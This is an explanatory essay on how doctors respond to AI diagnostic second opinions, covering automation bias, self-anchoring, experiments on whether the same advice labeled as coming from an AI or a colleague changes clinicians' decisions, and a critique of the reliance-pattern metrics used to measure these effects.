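# Anchoring and deference when doctors review a machine's second opinion

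## What a machine's second opinion is and how it can mislead

In medicine, a second opinion is a further judgment on a case that someone has already judged or is judging. It may come from another doctor, but it now often comes from a program that takes in an X-ray, a heart tracing or a list of symptoms and gives a finding, a diagnosis or a score for how likely a disease is. Usually a doctor still makes the decision and answers for it, so the program's output is advice, and its effect on the patient depends on how the doctor uses it. Doctors can follow wrong advice, reject right advice, or feel reassured when the program makes the same mistake they did. How often these things happen depends on more than the software's accuracy, but *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (Kocak and Cuocolo, 2026) points out that most studies test the software alone.

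Such tools are common in some parts of medicine and scarce in others. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026) reported in *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains* that 75% of UK radiology departments use AI, up from 69% in 2024, and that 58% use it to help radiologists pick out features on scans. Across US medicine as a whole, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 72% of physicians used AI in their practice, but only 17% used it to assist diagnosis. Summaries of research and paperwork were more common uses.

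### Who judges first, and who decides

Sometimes the doctor makes a judgment before seeing the machine's opinion, an order called "human-first". For example, an orthopedic surgeon looks at a spinal X-ray, decides that there is no fracture, and only then sees what the software found. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) pool six human-first studies in *Calibrating Reliance*. In one of them, seven orthopedic specialists of varying experience examined 12 spinal X-rays, recorded a diagnosis for each, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. The experimenters simulated the AI by preparing advice that was 78% accurate and presenting it as a system's output.

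In other settings the doctor checks a reading that the machine made first. For example, software commonly produces a preliminary interpretation of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and a physician confirms or amends it. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, examined how often physicians changed the software's interpretation in 159,630 ECGs from 2011 to 2023. They note that the commercial systems, though widely used, still require this manual review. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) reported that about 39% of automatic readings were wrong in tracings from 526 patients.

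The same "AI-first" order is possible with other kinds of test. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on which either an AI system or a colleague had already marked suspicious areas. They could accept the marks, dismiss them or add their own. A doctor who works this way may never form an opinion independent of the earlier reading.

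In breast screening, a further doctor may also have to settle a disagreement between a colleague and a machine. In the UK's National Health Service, two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took the records of about 45,600 women, replaced the second reader with an AI system, and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. The number of cases that needed arbitration rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the use of AI during actual screening. Two or three senior readers looked at a mammogram again, with the AI tool's marks in front of them, if the human readers had decided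 against recall but the tool had flagged the case for recall.

Unlike the surgeon or the physician with the ECG, the arbiter reviews two opinions, neither of which is their own. Arbiters also see only a selected set of cases. One of the two centers that Warren and colleagues studied sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every recall. No one at either center looked again at a mammogram that the first reader and the AI system had both classified as normal.

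### Two kinds of error, counted

A false positive occurs when a reader or a test reports a disease that is not there, and a false negative occurs when either one misses a disease that is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears.

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reports results from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammogram reading with or without AI support. For every 10,000 women in the group with AI support, about 80 had a cancer. Screening found 64 of these, a sensitivity of about 80%, compared with 73.8% without AI. The other 16 or so were false negatives, cancers that surfaced before the next screening round. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Since some 9,920 of the 10,000 women had no cancer, the remaining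 1.5% came to about 150 false positives, which outnumbered cancers by more than two to one among the women recalled.

This imbalance affects how a doctor should treat a warning. When the AI system was the second reader in the UK study, it or the first reader flagged about eleven women without cancer for every woman with it, before any arbitration. An arbiter who dismissed a flag was therefore usually right, and percentages from Warren and colleagues imply that arbitration prevented about 3,900 needless recalls. Arbiters also overruled the AI system on 93 women who had cancer. It would be unfair to count all 93 decisions as blunders, because 80 of the cancers came to light only later, between screenings or at the next round. Experts had also marked the position of the cancer for 84 of the women, and for 36 of these the system had flagged the woman but not located the tumor correctly.

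### One patient, from initial judgment to final judgment

In a hypothetical case, a woman's mammogram shows a small mass with faint spikes at its edge, a possible sign of cancer. The mass is in fact malignant. The example draws on several cases that Conti and colleagues (2026) use in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* to illustrate errors in breast imaging.

The radiologist's initial judgment can go wrong before the software is involved. If the woman's record mentions a harmless cyst in the same place, the radiologist may take the mass for the old cyst and fail to notice that it has grown. If the software's score is already on the screen, the radiologist's initial judgment is no longer independent of it.

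Suppose the radiologist correctly suspects cancer, but the software then gives the mass a low score. Changing one's judgment to match a machine that disagrees is called *deference*, and keeping it is called *determination*. In this case, deference would send a woman with cancer home. The terms describe what the doctor did, not who was right, so researchers also record whether the initial judgment, the advice and the final judgment were each correct.

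A radiologist can also err by sticking to their own judgment, for example by still thinking a mass harmless after the software has correctly given it a high score. Holding on to one's own wrong initial judgment after correct advice is called *self-anchoring*. Cabitza and colleagues list several older names for much the same habit, including belief perseverance, cognitive inertia and egocentric advice discounting.

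The radiologist and the software may also both wrongly judge the mass harmless. This is a *false confirmation*, in which a machine agrees with a doctor who is wrong. Their agreement gives the radiologist no reason to look again, and the radiologist may be more confident in the final judgment than in the initial one.

A machine's second opinion can also mislead a doctor who has made no initial judgment. Suppose that during a busy session the software marks nothing on an image, and the radiologist signs the report as normal without looking closely. Conti and colleagues give this as their example of *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, so that the machine's errors become the user's.

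### Omission and commission

Much of the early work on automation bias concerned flying. The psychologist Linda Skitka, who worked on it with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, separates two forms in *Automation*, a report to NASA. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. A radiologist who misses a problem on a mammogram because the software did not mark it makes an error of omission, and one who drops a well-founded suspicion because of a low score makes an error of commission.

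Skitka's first study measured both. Eighty undergraduates performed a simplified flying task on a computer, keeping a target centered with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

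The students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They underrated the aid but still followed it against gauges they knew to be accurate, so blind faith does not explain this very well. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events (88.67) than students without it (83.68).

A simulated cockpit differs from a clinic, and the participants were students, not pilots. The bigger difference is probably that the gauges were never wrong, so following the aid against them was plainly a mistake. A radiologist has only a fallible reading of the image, so yielding to the software can be reasonable even when it turns out badly. Still, the basic finding is not limited to students. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experimental work and concluded that imperfect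 decision aids lead to errors of both omission and commission. They also found that complacency, which is paying less attention to an automated task when other tasks compete for it, affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not prevent it.

### Anchoring on the machine, or on oneself

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They observed that people often make an estimate by adjusting an initial value, and that they typically adjust too little, so the estimate ends up too close to that value.

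In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants who saw the wheel land on 10, and 45 among those who saw it land on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

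In a less famous experiment from the same paper, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Some saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and others saw the same numbers in ascending order. Nobody can finish the multiplication in that time, so people presumably work out the first few steps and extrapolate. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had anchored on the results of their own unfinished calculations, rather than on a number given to them by an experimenter.

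A doctor who gets a machine's second opinion can anchor on the machine's answer or on their own initial judgment. Doctors who anchor on the machine's answer stay too close to it and adopt its mistakes. Those who anchor on their own judgment, which is called self-anchoring, revise it too little when the machine is right. Remedies are difficult because reducing one kind of anchoring can increase the other. Asking doctors to write down a judgment before they see the advice should weaken the machine's influence, but it also gives them an answer of their own to defend.

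A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about Africa, so any pull it has on an estimate is an error. But a diagnosis from a decent AI system does carry information, and a doctor ought to move toward it to some degree. Only the excess movement is anchoring, and measuring it requires knowing how much the advice was worth. Tversky and Kahneman regarded such mental shortcuts as economical and usually effective, though they lead to predictable errors.

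A similar difficulty affects self-anchoring. Some doctors ignore advice because they distrust its source. Kocak and Cuocolo call this algorithmic aversion and list earlier bad experience with a system among its causes. Cabitza and colleagues calculate self-anchoring from counts of right and wrong decisions, so their measure cannot distinguish a doctor who rejects correct advice out of distrust from one who rejects it out of attachment to a first impression.

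### Changing one's mind is not a bias

Deference can be useful. The purpose of a second opinion is to give a doctor who is wrong good advice so that they can correct the error, and every such correction counts as deference.

When a doctor and a machine disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bone is broken, exactly one of them is right. If the machine is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, a doctor who always defers to it makes 30 errors, each of which looks like automation bias, while a doctor who never defers avoids those 30 errors but makes 70 others. To do better than always deferring, a doctor has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. For example, rejecting 20 of the machine's 30 wrong answers and 10 of its 70 right ones leaves 80 correct judgments. To do this, the doctor needs some way to tell good advice from bad, such as another look at the image, an older scan for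 comparison or a further test.

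## Cabitza's 2019 experiment: a colleague's opinion against a machine's

In *Biases Affecting Human Decision Making in AI-Supported Second Opinion Settings*, Cabitza (2019) studied doctors who have to settle a disagreement between a colleague and a machine. These doctors can look at the image again, but their decision may also depend on who gave each opinion. Cabitza called such disagreements a neglected consequence of using AI in diagnosis. He wanted to know whether the earlier opinions influence the final decision, and whether doctors trust the human opinion more than the machine's.

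Either effect could harm patients. Hospitals ask for another reading partly because a fresh reader may catch an error, but that check is weaker than it looks if earlier opinions sway the reader. If the reader also favors colleagues regardless of who is right, patients are worse off whenever the machine was right and the colleague was wrong.

### What the doctors did

More than 70 doctors interpreted ECGs from ECG Wave-Maven, an online collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Cabitza collected 249 interpretations in the first part of the study and 62 in the second, an average of only about four per doctor.

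Two cardiologists scored the answers. They accepted a diagnosis if it matched the official one for that ECG or was close enough to have led to appropriate treatment. This rule is sensible because different diagnoses can call for the same drug. But it leaves room for the scorers' judgment, so it works best when they don't know what advice each doctor received.

To test whether doctors treated the two sources differently, Cabitza counted how many discarded the advice they got. He put the counts in a two-by-two table and applied Fisher's exact test, a standard check of whether a difference between two small groups could easily be due to chance.

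Cabitza reports significant effects on the accuracy of the doctors' decisions and "a sort of 'prejudice against the machine'", which varied with the respondent's profile. The chapter is behind a paywall, and its free abstract and notes leave out the detailed results, including the accuracy scores, whether accuracy rose or fell, how many doctors discarded each kind of advice, and which doctors were most prejudiced. Earlier opinions could plausibly have improved accuracy when they were right and reduced it when they were wrong.

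"Prejudice" is a strong word for discarding a machine's advice more often than a colleague's. Doctors would have good reason to do so if the colleague's interpretations were better. Even if the two were equally good in the experiment, doctors might already have had reason to distrust the machine. Someone who has spent years correcting automatic ECG readings, a task that Cabitza's notes call "ECG overreading", has evidence against the machine that made them, though perhaps not against a different one.

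The gap could also come from leniency toward the colleague. In a note, Cabitza mentions "truth bias", the tendency to overestimate how often other people tell the truth, and so to confirm what they say, mainly to avoid discomfort. Contradicting a fellow doctor is presumably more uncomfortable than contradicting a program. A doctor could then reject the machine more often while judging its advice fairly, and the remedy would be to make it easier to disagree with colleagues. Counting discarded advice is not enough to tell these explanations apart or to show whether discarding it was a mistake. Cabitza's later measures can show whether it was a mistake.

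### What samples of this size can show

In a made-up example, 31 doctors receive a colleague's interpretation and 9 discard it, while another 31 receive a machine's and 18 discard it. Fisher's test takes the total of 27 discards as fixed and calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven if the source made no difference. The result is about 4%, just under the conventional 5% threshold for significance. If 10 doctors had discarded the colleague's interpretation instead of 9, the result would be about 7%, which is not significant.

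With 62 answers, the test would detect a difference only if doctors discarded the machine's advice at least about twice as often as the colleague's. If around half of the doctors discard the advice, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 31 is about plus or minus 25 percentage points. With all 249 interpretations from the first part, split equally, it would be about 12 points. The public notes do not give the actual split.

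Even these margins are too narrow, because they were calculated as if every answer were independent. A doctor who distrusts machines will probably distrust them on every ECG, so four answers from one doctor give less information than one answer from each of four doctors.

The evidence for the finding about profiles is even weaker. Comparing cardiologists with other doctors, for example, divides the sample again. Four groups drawn from 62 answers would have 15 or 16 each, and the margin of error for comparing two of them would be about 35 percentage points. Small studies that reach significance also tend to exaggerate the difference, because only an unusually large one is significant in a small sample. Cabitza's experiment is a reason to suspect that doctors hold machines to a different standard, but it would be a poor guide to the size of the difference even if all the counts were public.

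### The same advice under two labels

Other researchers have isolated the effect of the source by giving people identical advice and changing only its attribution. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also look at chest X-rays often but have less training in reading them. All practiced in the US or Canada.

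Each physician received a chest X-ray, a short history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis for eight patients, and then diagnosed them. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two. One group read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the other that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a track record on par with experts in the field, so the physicians had no grounds to think one source more accurate than the other. Human experts had prepared all the advice, so CHEST-AI was a *simulated AI*, like the one in the spinal X-ray experiment.

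The physicians used seven-point scales to say how far they agreed with the advice, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from the AI. The other physicians rated it about a fifth of a point lower, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The label made no significant difference to either group's final diagnoses, but the quality of the advice had a large effect. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other physicians performed about 38% better.

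Gaube and colleagues scored physicians as correct if they agreed with right advice or disagreed with wrong advice, whatever diagnosis they offered in its place. The accuracy score therefore reflects whether each physician accepted or rejected the advice, so it mostly can't hide a difference in how often physicians followed it.

If the physicians had simply followed the AI less, they would have done worse on the six patients with right advice and better on the two with wrong advice, so the label's effect would have depended on whether the advice was right. Gaube and colleagues tested for that pattern and did not find it, although the result for the physicians outside radiology (p = 0.105) was not far from the usual threshold for significance. The study also does not rule out a moderate effect. Judging by the margins of error for radiologists, the label could have changed the odds of a correct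 answer by a factor of about two without the study reliably detecting it.

Radiologists gave the AI lower ratings but followed it anyway. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists really thought, since some may have given the answers they felt were expected of them. It is also possible that many of the physicians were not evaluating the advice closely. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians followed the wrong advice both times they received it, while another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others rejected it both times. None of the personal characteristics measured, including attitudes toward AI, significantly predicted who would follow the wrong advice.

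The setting may have encouraged participants to accept the advice. They did the exercise online in 10 to 15 minutes for a raffle entry, and no patient depended on their answers. Most were also early in their careers. They saw the advice together with the case, whereas doctors normally ask a colleague after they have looked for themselves. Gaube and colleagues think the suggested diagnosis may have anchored the physicians and led them to look for features that fitted it.

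In an experiment with a real AI model, dermatologists behaved much like the radiologists. For *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), clinicians looked at skin lesions and decided whether to biopsy them, before and after seeing advice. The advice came from an image-recognition model that the researchers had trained, but some participants believed it came from a person. The clinicians were about as likely to respond to it under either label, but laypeople doing a task about art responded more often to advice labeled as AI and gained more accuracy from it. The paper's caution that human advice in a clinic usually comes from a known and trusted colleague applies to all these experiments. "Dr. S. Johnson" was described favorably but was a stranger to the participants.

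The most recent experiment moves from images to consultations, in which a physician asks a specialist how to handle a case. According to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty in a randomized study rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed an AI or a specialist had written them. The report's summary gives no sample size, so it is hard to say how large a difference "nearly identical" could hide.

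### When two opinions conflict

These experiments do not quite repeat Cabitza's, because he was interested in doctors who have two conflicting opinions in front of them. Gaube and colleagues deliberately showed each physician advice from only one source, because they worried that people who saw both might adjust their ratings to fit their existing attitudes toward AI. That was reasonable for their purposes, but someone who arbitrates between a colleague and a machine always sees both. If seeing the two side by side brings out the preference, experiments with one source at a time will not detect it.

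*Who is Trusted for a Second Opinion?* (Detjen, Densky and colleagues, 2025) did compare a physician with an AI, but its participants took the role of patients. The 339 participants imagined they had been through breast screening, received a recommendation from each source, and decided whether to have a biopsy. When both recommended a biopsy, 99% agreed to have one. When both advised against it, 25% wanted one anyway. When the two disagreed, 97% chose a biopsy if the physician recommended it and 66% if the AI did.

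Those last two figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot describe the same conflict. The 97% presumably refers to cases where the physician recommended a biopsy and the AI did not. On that reading, disagreement from the AI lowered acceptance only from 99% to 97%, while disagreement from the physician lowered it to 66%. Participants therefore gave the physician's opinion much more weight, but most still overrode the physician when only the AI recommended a biopsy.

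Detjen and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. An unnecessary biopsy is unpleasant, but a missed cancer can be fatal, so a cautious person may act on a warning from a source they trust less. This makes it harder to infer trust from behavior. Researchers who looked only at cases where the AI recommended the biopsy would conclude that people side with machines against doctors, while those who looked only at the opposite cases would conclude that people ignore machines almost completely.

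In a task outside medicine, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) examined what happens when a person who already has an AI recommendation receives a second opinion. Some participants believed the second opinion came from other people, and others believed it came from another AI model. The effect depended on how often the second opinion agreed with the first AI, and the stated source made little difference. Second opinions from either source made participants less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but more likely to reject it when it was right. This is some evidence against the idea that people automatically favor a human opinion over an AI's when they have both, although the "human peers" in this study were not expert colleagues.

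Evidence from a real screening program suggests the opposite. BioWorld describes an analysis of a prospective trial, published in *Radiology* by researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet. Radiologists tended to trust their own and their colleagues' readings of mammograms far more than the AI's, even when the AI was much more accurate. Because they were working radiologists with real patients, this finding deserves more weight than a web survey as evidence of what happens in practice.

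The trial is less informative about why, because the AI and the radiologists flag different women, and the images themselves may differ in how convincing they look. A radiologist can easily dismiss the software's mark on tissue that looks normal to human eyes, even if the software has picked up something real, but might well dismiss the same mark from a colleague. Only an experiment that labels the same mark sometimes as the machine's and sometimes as a colleague's can separate distrust of the machine from disagreement about the image.

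### Saying and doing

Surveys and rating scales record what people say about AI, and the results vary with the question. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, a survey of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia, 82% said they trusted AI-based recommendations at least partially, but 64% also believed AI would always need human oversight. A physician can consistently hold both views, and neither shows what that physician does when the software disagrees with a colleague. Thompson (2026) reports in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* that American doctors are warier of AI-driven decisions than patients are. That question concerns handing over a decision, which is a bigger step than taking advice.

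Patients also have reservations about medical advice when they are told AI was involved. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,280 participants in total. Participants saw identical medical advice attributed to a physician, an AI, or an AI working with a physician. They judged the advice less reliable and less empathetic if they believed AI had any part in it, and they said they would be less willing to follow it. Willingness to follow advice is closer to behavior than a trust rating is, but it is still self-reported. Gaube's radiologists also rated the AI's advice lower, with no detectable difference in what they did.

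Doctors are often said to resist advice from algorithms. In 2026, Medical Economics reported that around 75% of studies on the subject find algorithmic aversion, with people overriding advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest in highly trained experts, including physicians. The ratings in Gaube's experiment fit that description well, since the specialists were the ones who marked the AI down, but their decisions do not.

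Clinicians' behavior in a 2026 experiment on ear disease can seem to support the same claim. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images taken inside the ear and then saw an AI's recommendation. When the recommendation contradicted their initial diagnosis, they accepted it 79% of the time. The rate was 84% for senior residents, 80% for junior residents and 66% for professors.

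The professors' figure is consistent with expert aversion to machines, and perhaps with Cabitza's finding that prejudice varied with the doctor's profile, but the study can't confirm such an aversion because nobody received the same recommendations under a human name. Professors might be just as slow to accept a correction from a colleague, in which case their resistance comes from confidence in their own judgment and not from the use of AI. An acceptance rate of two-thirds is also hard to reconcile with a strong prejudice.

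### Changed attitudes or different tasks

Cabitza found a prejudice in 2019, and internal medicine faculty showed none in 2026. Doctors have become more familiar with AI in that time, and the software has improved greatly. But growing familiarity does not explain this difference very well, because Gaube's physicians and the dermatologists were already treating the two labels alike in 2021, two years after Cabitza's paper.

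There is also no clear shift in ratings among similar doctors. Radiologists in 2021 rated AI advice lower than human advice, while the faculty in 2026 rated them the same. But the 2026 faculty were internists, and the internal and emergency physicians in Gaube's study had not shown a significant difference in ratings either. Repeating the radiology experiment with the original X-rays and labels would make a real shift easier to detect.

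Differences between the tasks probably explain more. Cabitza's doctors worked with ECGs, for which automatic interpretation had a long and mixed record, whereas CHEST-AI came with an assurance that it performed as well as experts. Cabitza's doctors also had to settle a disagreement between two sources, while doctors in the label experiments saw one source at a time. The patients in Detjen's experiment also faced a conflict, and they favored the physician. This doesn't prove that conflict creates the preference, because Detjen's participants differed from Gaube's in other ways too. Cabitza's samples were also small, so chance is another possible explanation.

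A direct test would give doctors pairs of conflicting interpretations, telling half of them that A came from a colleague and B from an AI, and telling the other half the reverse. If the names didn't matter, the doctors would choose the interpretation attributed to the colleague half of the time overall, even if one interpretation was better. With about 200 independent decisions, the test would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a 60–40 preference for the colleague. With 62 decisions, it would have the same chance only if the preference were about two to one.

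## How reliance on advice is measured

In 2019, Cabitza measured reliance by counting discarded advice. This count leaves out whether the advice was right and what the doctor thought before seeing it. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) recorded both in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* by marking the initial judgment, the advice and the final judgment in each case as right (1) or wrong (0). The three digits, in that order, form the *reliance pattern*. If a doctor correctly sees a fracture, the machine reports none and the doctor accepts the machine's answer, the pattern is 100.

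Three digits allow eight patterns, each with its own name and associated bias. The last column gives made-up counts for a doctor who reads 1,000 yes-or-no cases with a machine's help.

| Pattern | What happened | Name | Associated bias | Invented cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Doctor and machine are both right, and the doctor stays right | Beneficial reliance | Confirmation bias in later cases | 580 |
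| 110 | Doctor and machine are both right, but the doctor switches to a wrong answer | Detrimental under-reliance | Extreme algorithmic aversion | 0 |
| 101 | Doctor keeps a right judgment against wrong advice | Beneficial self-reliance | Algorithmic aversion | 90 |
| 100 | Doctor gives up a right judgment for wrong advice | Detrimental over-reliance | Automation bias | 30 |
| 011 | Doctor corrects a wrong judgment after right advice | Beneficial over-reliance | Algorithm appreciation | 90 |
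| 010 | Doctor keeps a wrong judgment against right advice | Detrimental self-reliance | Self-anchoring bias | 130 |
| 001 | Doctor and machine are both wrong, but the doctor switches to the right answer | Beneficial under-reliance | Extreme algorithmic aversion | 5 |
| 000 | Doctor and machine are both wrong, and the doctor stays wrong | Detrimental reliance | Automation complacency | 75 |

The 2023 paper listed "conservatism bias" for 010. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) changed this to "self-anchoring bias" and called the whole column "facilitating biases", meaning tendencies that make a pattern more likely. This is why the column lists biases even for good decisions. A doctor who rejects wrong advice (101) may dislike algorithms or may simply have read the image well.

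Cabitza and colleagues use "over-reliance" for any case in which a doctor sides with the machine against their own judgment, whether or not the final decision is right. Other researchers use the word only for errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes for naming the same eight patterns. Pattern 011, in which a doctor corrects a mistake by siding with the machine, is called "beneficial over-reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "appropriate reliance" in the oldest.

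The hypothetical doctor is right in 700 of 1,000 cases (70.0%) before seeing the machine's advice and in 765 (76.5%) after. The machine is right in 800 (80.0%). The advice helps, but the doctor would have done even better by copying all of the machine's answers.

The patterns require an initial judgment, so researchers can use them only in human-first studies. They also work best for yes-or-no questions, where any two wrong answers are the same. The ECG readers in the 2023 paper typed their diagnoses as free text, so a reader could have replaced one wrong diagnosis with the machine's different wrong diagnosis, and the pattern would still have been 000.

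In patterns 110 and 001, a doctor abandons an answer that the machine has just supported. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues assume in *Five Degrees of Separation* that these patterns are rare enough to ignore, but they were not quite that rare in the spinal X-ray study. Campagner and colleagues report that the orthopedists in that study changed their judgment in 24% of cases but moved toward the machine in only 19%. The other 5% is about four of 84 decisions. To explain these changes, Campagner and colleagues suggest that people who doubt themselves may also start to doubt a machine that agrees with them.

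### Yielding and holding firm

Deference and determination concern only the cases in which the initial judgment and the advice conflict. Writing N₁₀₀ for the number of cases with pattern 100, and so on, the number of disagreements on a yes-or-no question is

$$D = N_{100} + N_{101} + N_{010} + N_{011}$$

and Cabitza and colleagues define

$$\text{Deference} = \frac{N_{100} + N_{011}}{D} \qquad \text{Determination} = \frac{N_{101} + N_{010}}{D}$$

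In the invented example, the doctor disagrees with the machine in 340 of 1,000 cases and switches to the machine's answer in 120 of them, so deference is 35% and determination is 65%. Campagner and colleagues also report a "deference strength", which divides those 120 cases by all 1,000 and gives 12%. Anyone comparing studies has to check which denominator the researchers used.

To separate good decisions from bad ones, Cabitza and colleagues count *misuse*, which is pattern 100, and *disuse*, which is pattern 010. The invented doctor has 30 cases of misuse and 130 of disuse. These raw counts depend partly on how often each kind of conflict arises, so it helps to turn them into shares:

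$$\frac{N_{100}}{N_{100}+N_{101}} = \frac{30}{120} = 25\% \qquad \frac{N_{010}}{N_{010}+N_{011}} = \frac{130}{220} = 59\%$$

The doctor abandons 25% of the right judgments that are followed by wrong advice, and rejects right advice in 59% of the cases where it could have corrected an error. Many researchers report the complements of these shares. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of right judgments that the doctor keeps after wrong advice, here 75%, and "relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong judgments that the doctor corrects after right advice, here 41%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses both measures and restricts them to cases of initial disagreement, because a person who already agreed with the machine has not clearly relied on it.

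That restriction can reverse a study's conclusion. Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review took the older approach, which looks only at the advice and the final judgment, and counts every final judgment that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. In the invented example, the machine is wrong 200 times, and the doctor ends up agreeing with it in 105 of those cases (53%). The machine is right 800 times, and the doctor ends up disagreeing in 130 (16%). By the older approach, this doctor seems to follow the machine far too readily. But in 75 of the 105 cases, the doctor had already made the same mistake alone. When the initial judgments are included, resistance to good advice is clearly the bigger problem.

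### The two bias scores

Cabitza and colleagues also condense misuse and disuse into two scores. Each compares the odds of a bad pattern with the odds of its good counterpart, then takes the natural logarithm. With N for the total number of cases, they are

$$\text{Automation bias} = \ln\frac{N_{100}/(N-N_{100})}{N_{101}/(N-N_{101})}$$

$$\text{Self-anchoring bias} = \ln\frac{N_{010}/(N-N_{010})}{N_{011}/(N-N_{011})}$$

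For the invented doctor, the automation-bias score is the logarithm of (30/970) ÷ (90/910), or about −1.16. The self-anchoring score is the logarithm of (130/870) ÷ (90/910), or about 0.41. Campagner and colleagues leave out the logarithm, so they would report 0.31 and 1.51 for the same doctor, and their neutral value is 1 instead of 0.

The automation-bias score is zero only when N₁₀₀ equals N₁₀₁, which means that wrong advice overturns half of the correct judgments it contradicts. Any smaller share gives a negative score, and a score of −1 corresponds to roughly 27%. Cabitza and colleagues found scores below −1 in all their studies and concluded that automation bias was negligible and misuse minimal. The scores do not support that conclusion. The invented doctor scores −1.16, yet 30 patients lose a correct diagnosis because of the machine.

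By the formula in *Under what influence*, the automation-bias ratio is 1 when relative self-reliance is 50%, and infinite when relative self-reliance is 0, meaning that nobody resists wrong advice. The paper mistakenly states that the ratio equals 1 if and only if relative self-reliance is 0.

High scores can be just as misleading. If the invented doctor copied the machine every time, all 120 right judgments that met wrong advice would become wrong and the automation-bias score would be infinite, yet accuracy would rise from 76.5% to 80%. A doctor who is much better than the machine has good reason to reject most of its contrary advice, and will get a high self-anchoring score for doing so. The scores describe how doctors settled their disagreements with the machine, but whether they settled them sensibly depends on how good the doctor and the machine are.

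Campagner and colleagues prefer these ratios to the simpler shares partly because the formulas use all N cases, which they expect to reduce uncertainty. In the invented example, the 880 additional cases do not reduce it, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the two small counts, 30 and 90. By the approximation in *Calibrating Reliance*, the variance of the automation-bias score is 1/30 + 1/970 + 1/90 + 1/910, or about 0.047. With only the 120 relevant cases, the logarithm of 30/90 has a variance of 1/30 + 1/90, or about 0.044.

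### The Appropriate Reliance score

The Appropriate Reliance score (AR) is meant to show in a single number how well doctors tell good advice from bad. Cabitza and colleagues define it as

$$AR = \frac{N_{011} + N_{101} + N_{001} + N_{000\downarrow} + N_{111\uparrow}}{N}$$

The arrows refer to the doctor's confidence, which most of these studies recorded before and after the advice, often on a six-point scale. A case in which everyone was right counts only if the doctor became more confident, and one in which everyone was wrong counts only if the doctor became less confident. Without this rule, the score would credit the advice even when a doctor ignored it and happened to agree. *Five Degrees of Separation* gives this reason for the rule, though its version of the formula omits pattern 001.

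The rule makes the score depend heavily on small changes in a rating. The invented doctor has 185 successes from patterns 011, 101 and 001. If confidence never moves in the right direction in the 111 and 000 cases, AR is 18.5%. If it does so in half of them, AR is about 51%, and if it always does, AR is 84%. On the grading scale that Cabitza and colleagues propose, these values are "insufficient", "very good" and "excellent", although the diagnoses are identical.

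AR can be low even when most decisions are good. It would be zero if the doctor and the machine were both right about every patient but the doctor's confidence never changed. Doctors who start at the top of the confidence scale cannot become more confident, so their correct judgments never count as successes when the machine agrees. But if a doctor misses a tumor, sees that the machine found none either, and becomes slightly less sure, the case counts as a success, even if the patient goes home undiagnosed.

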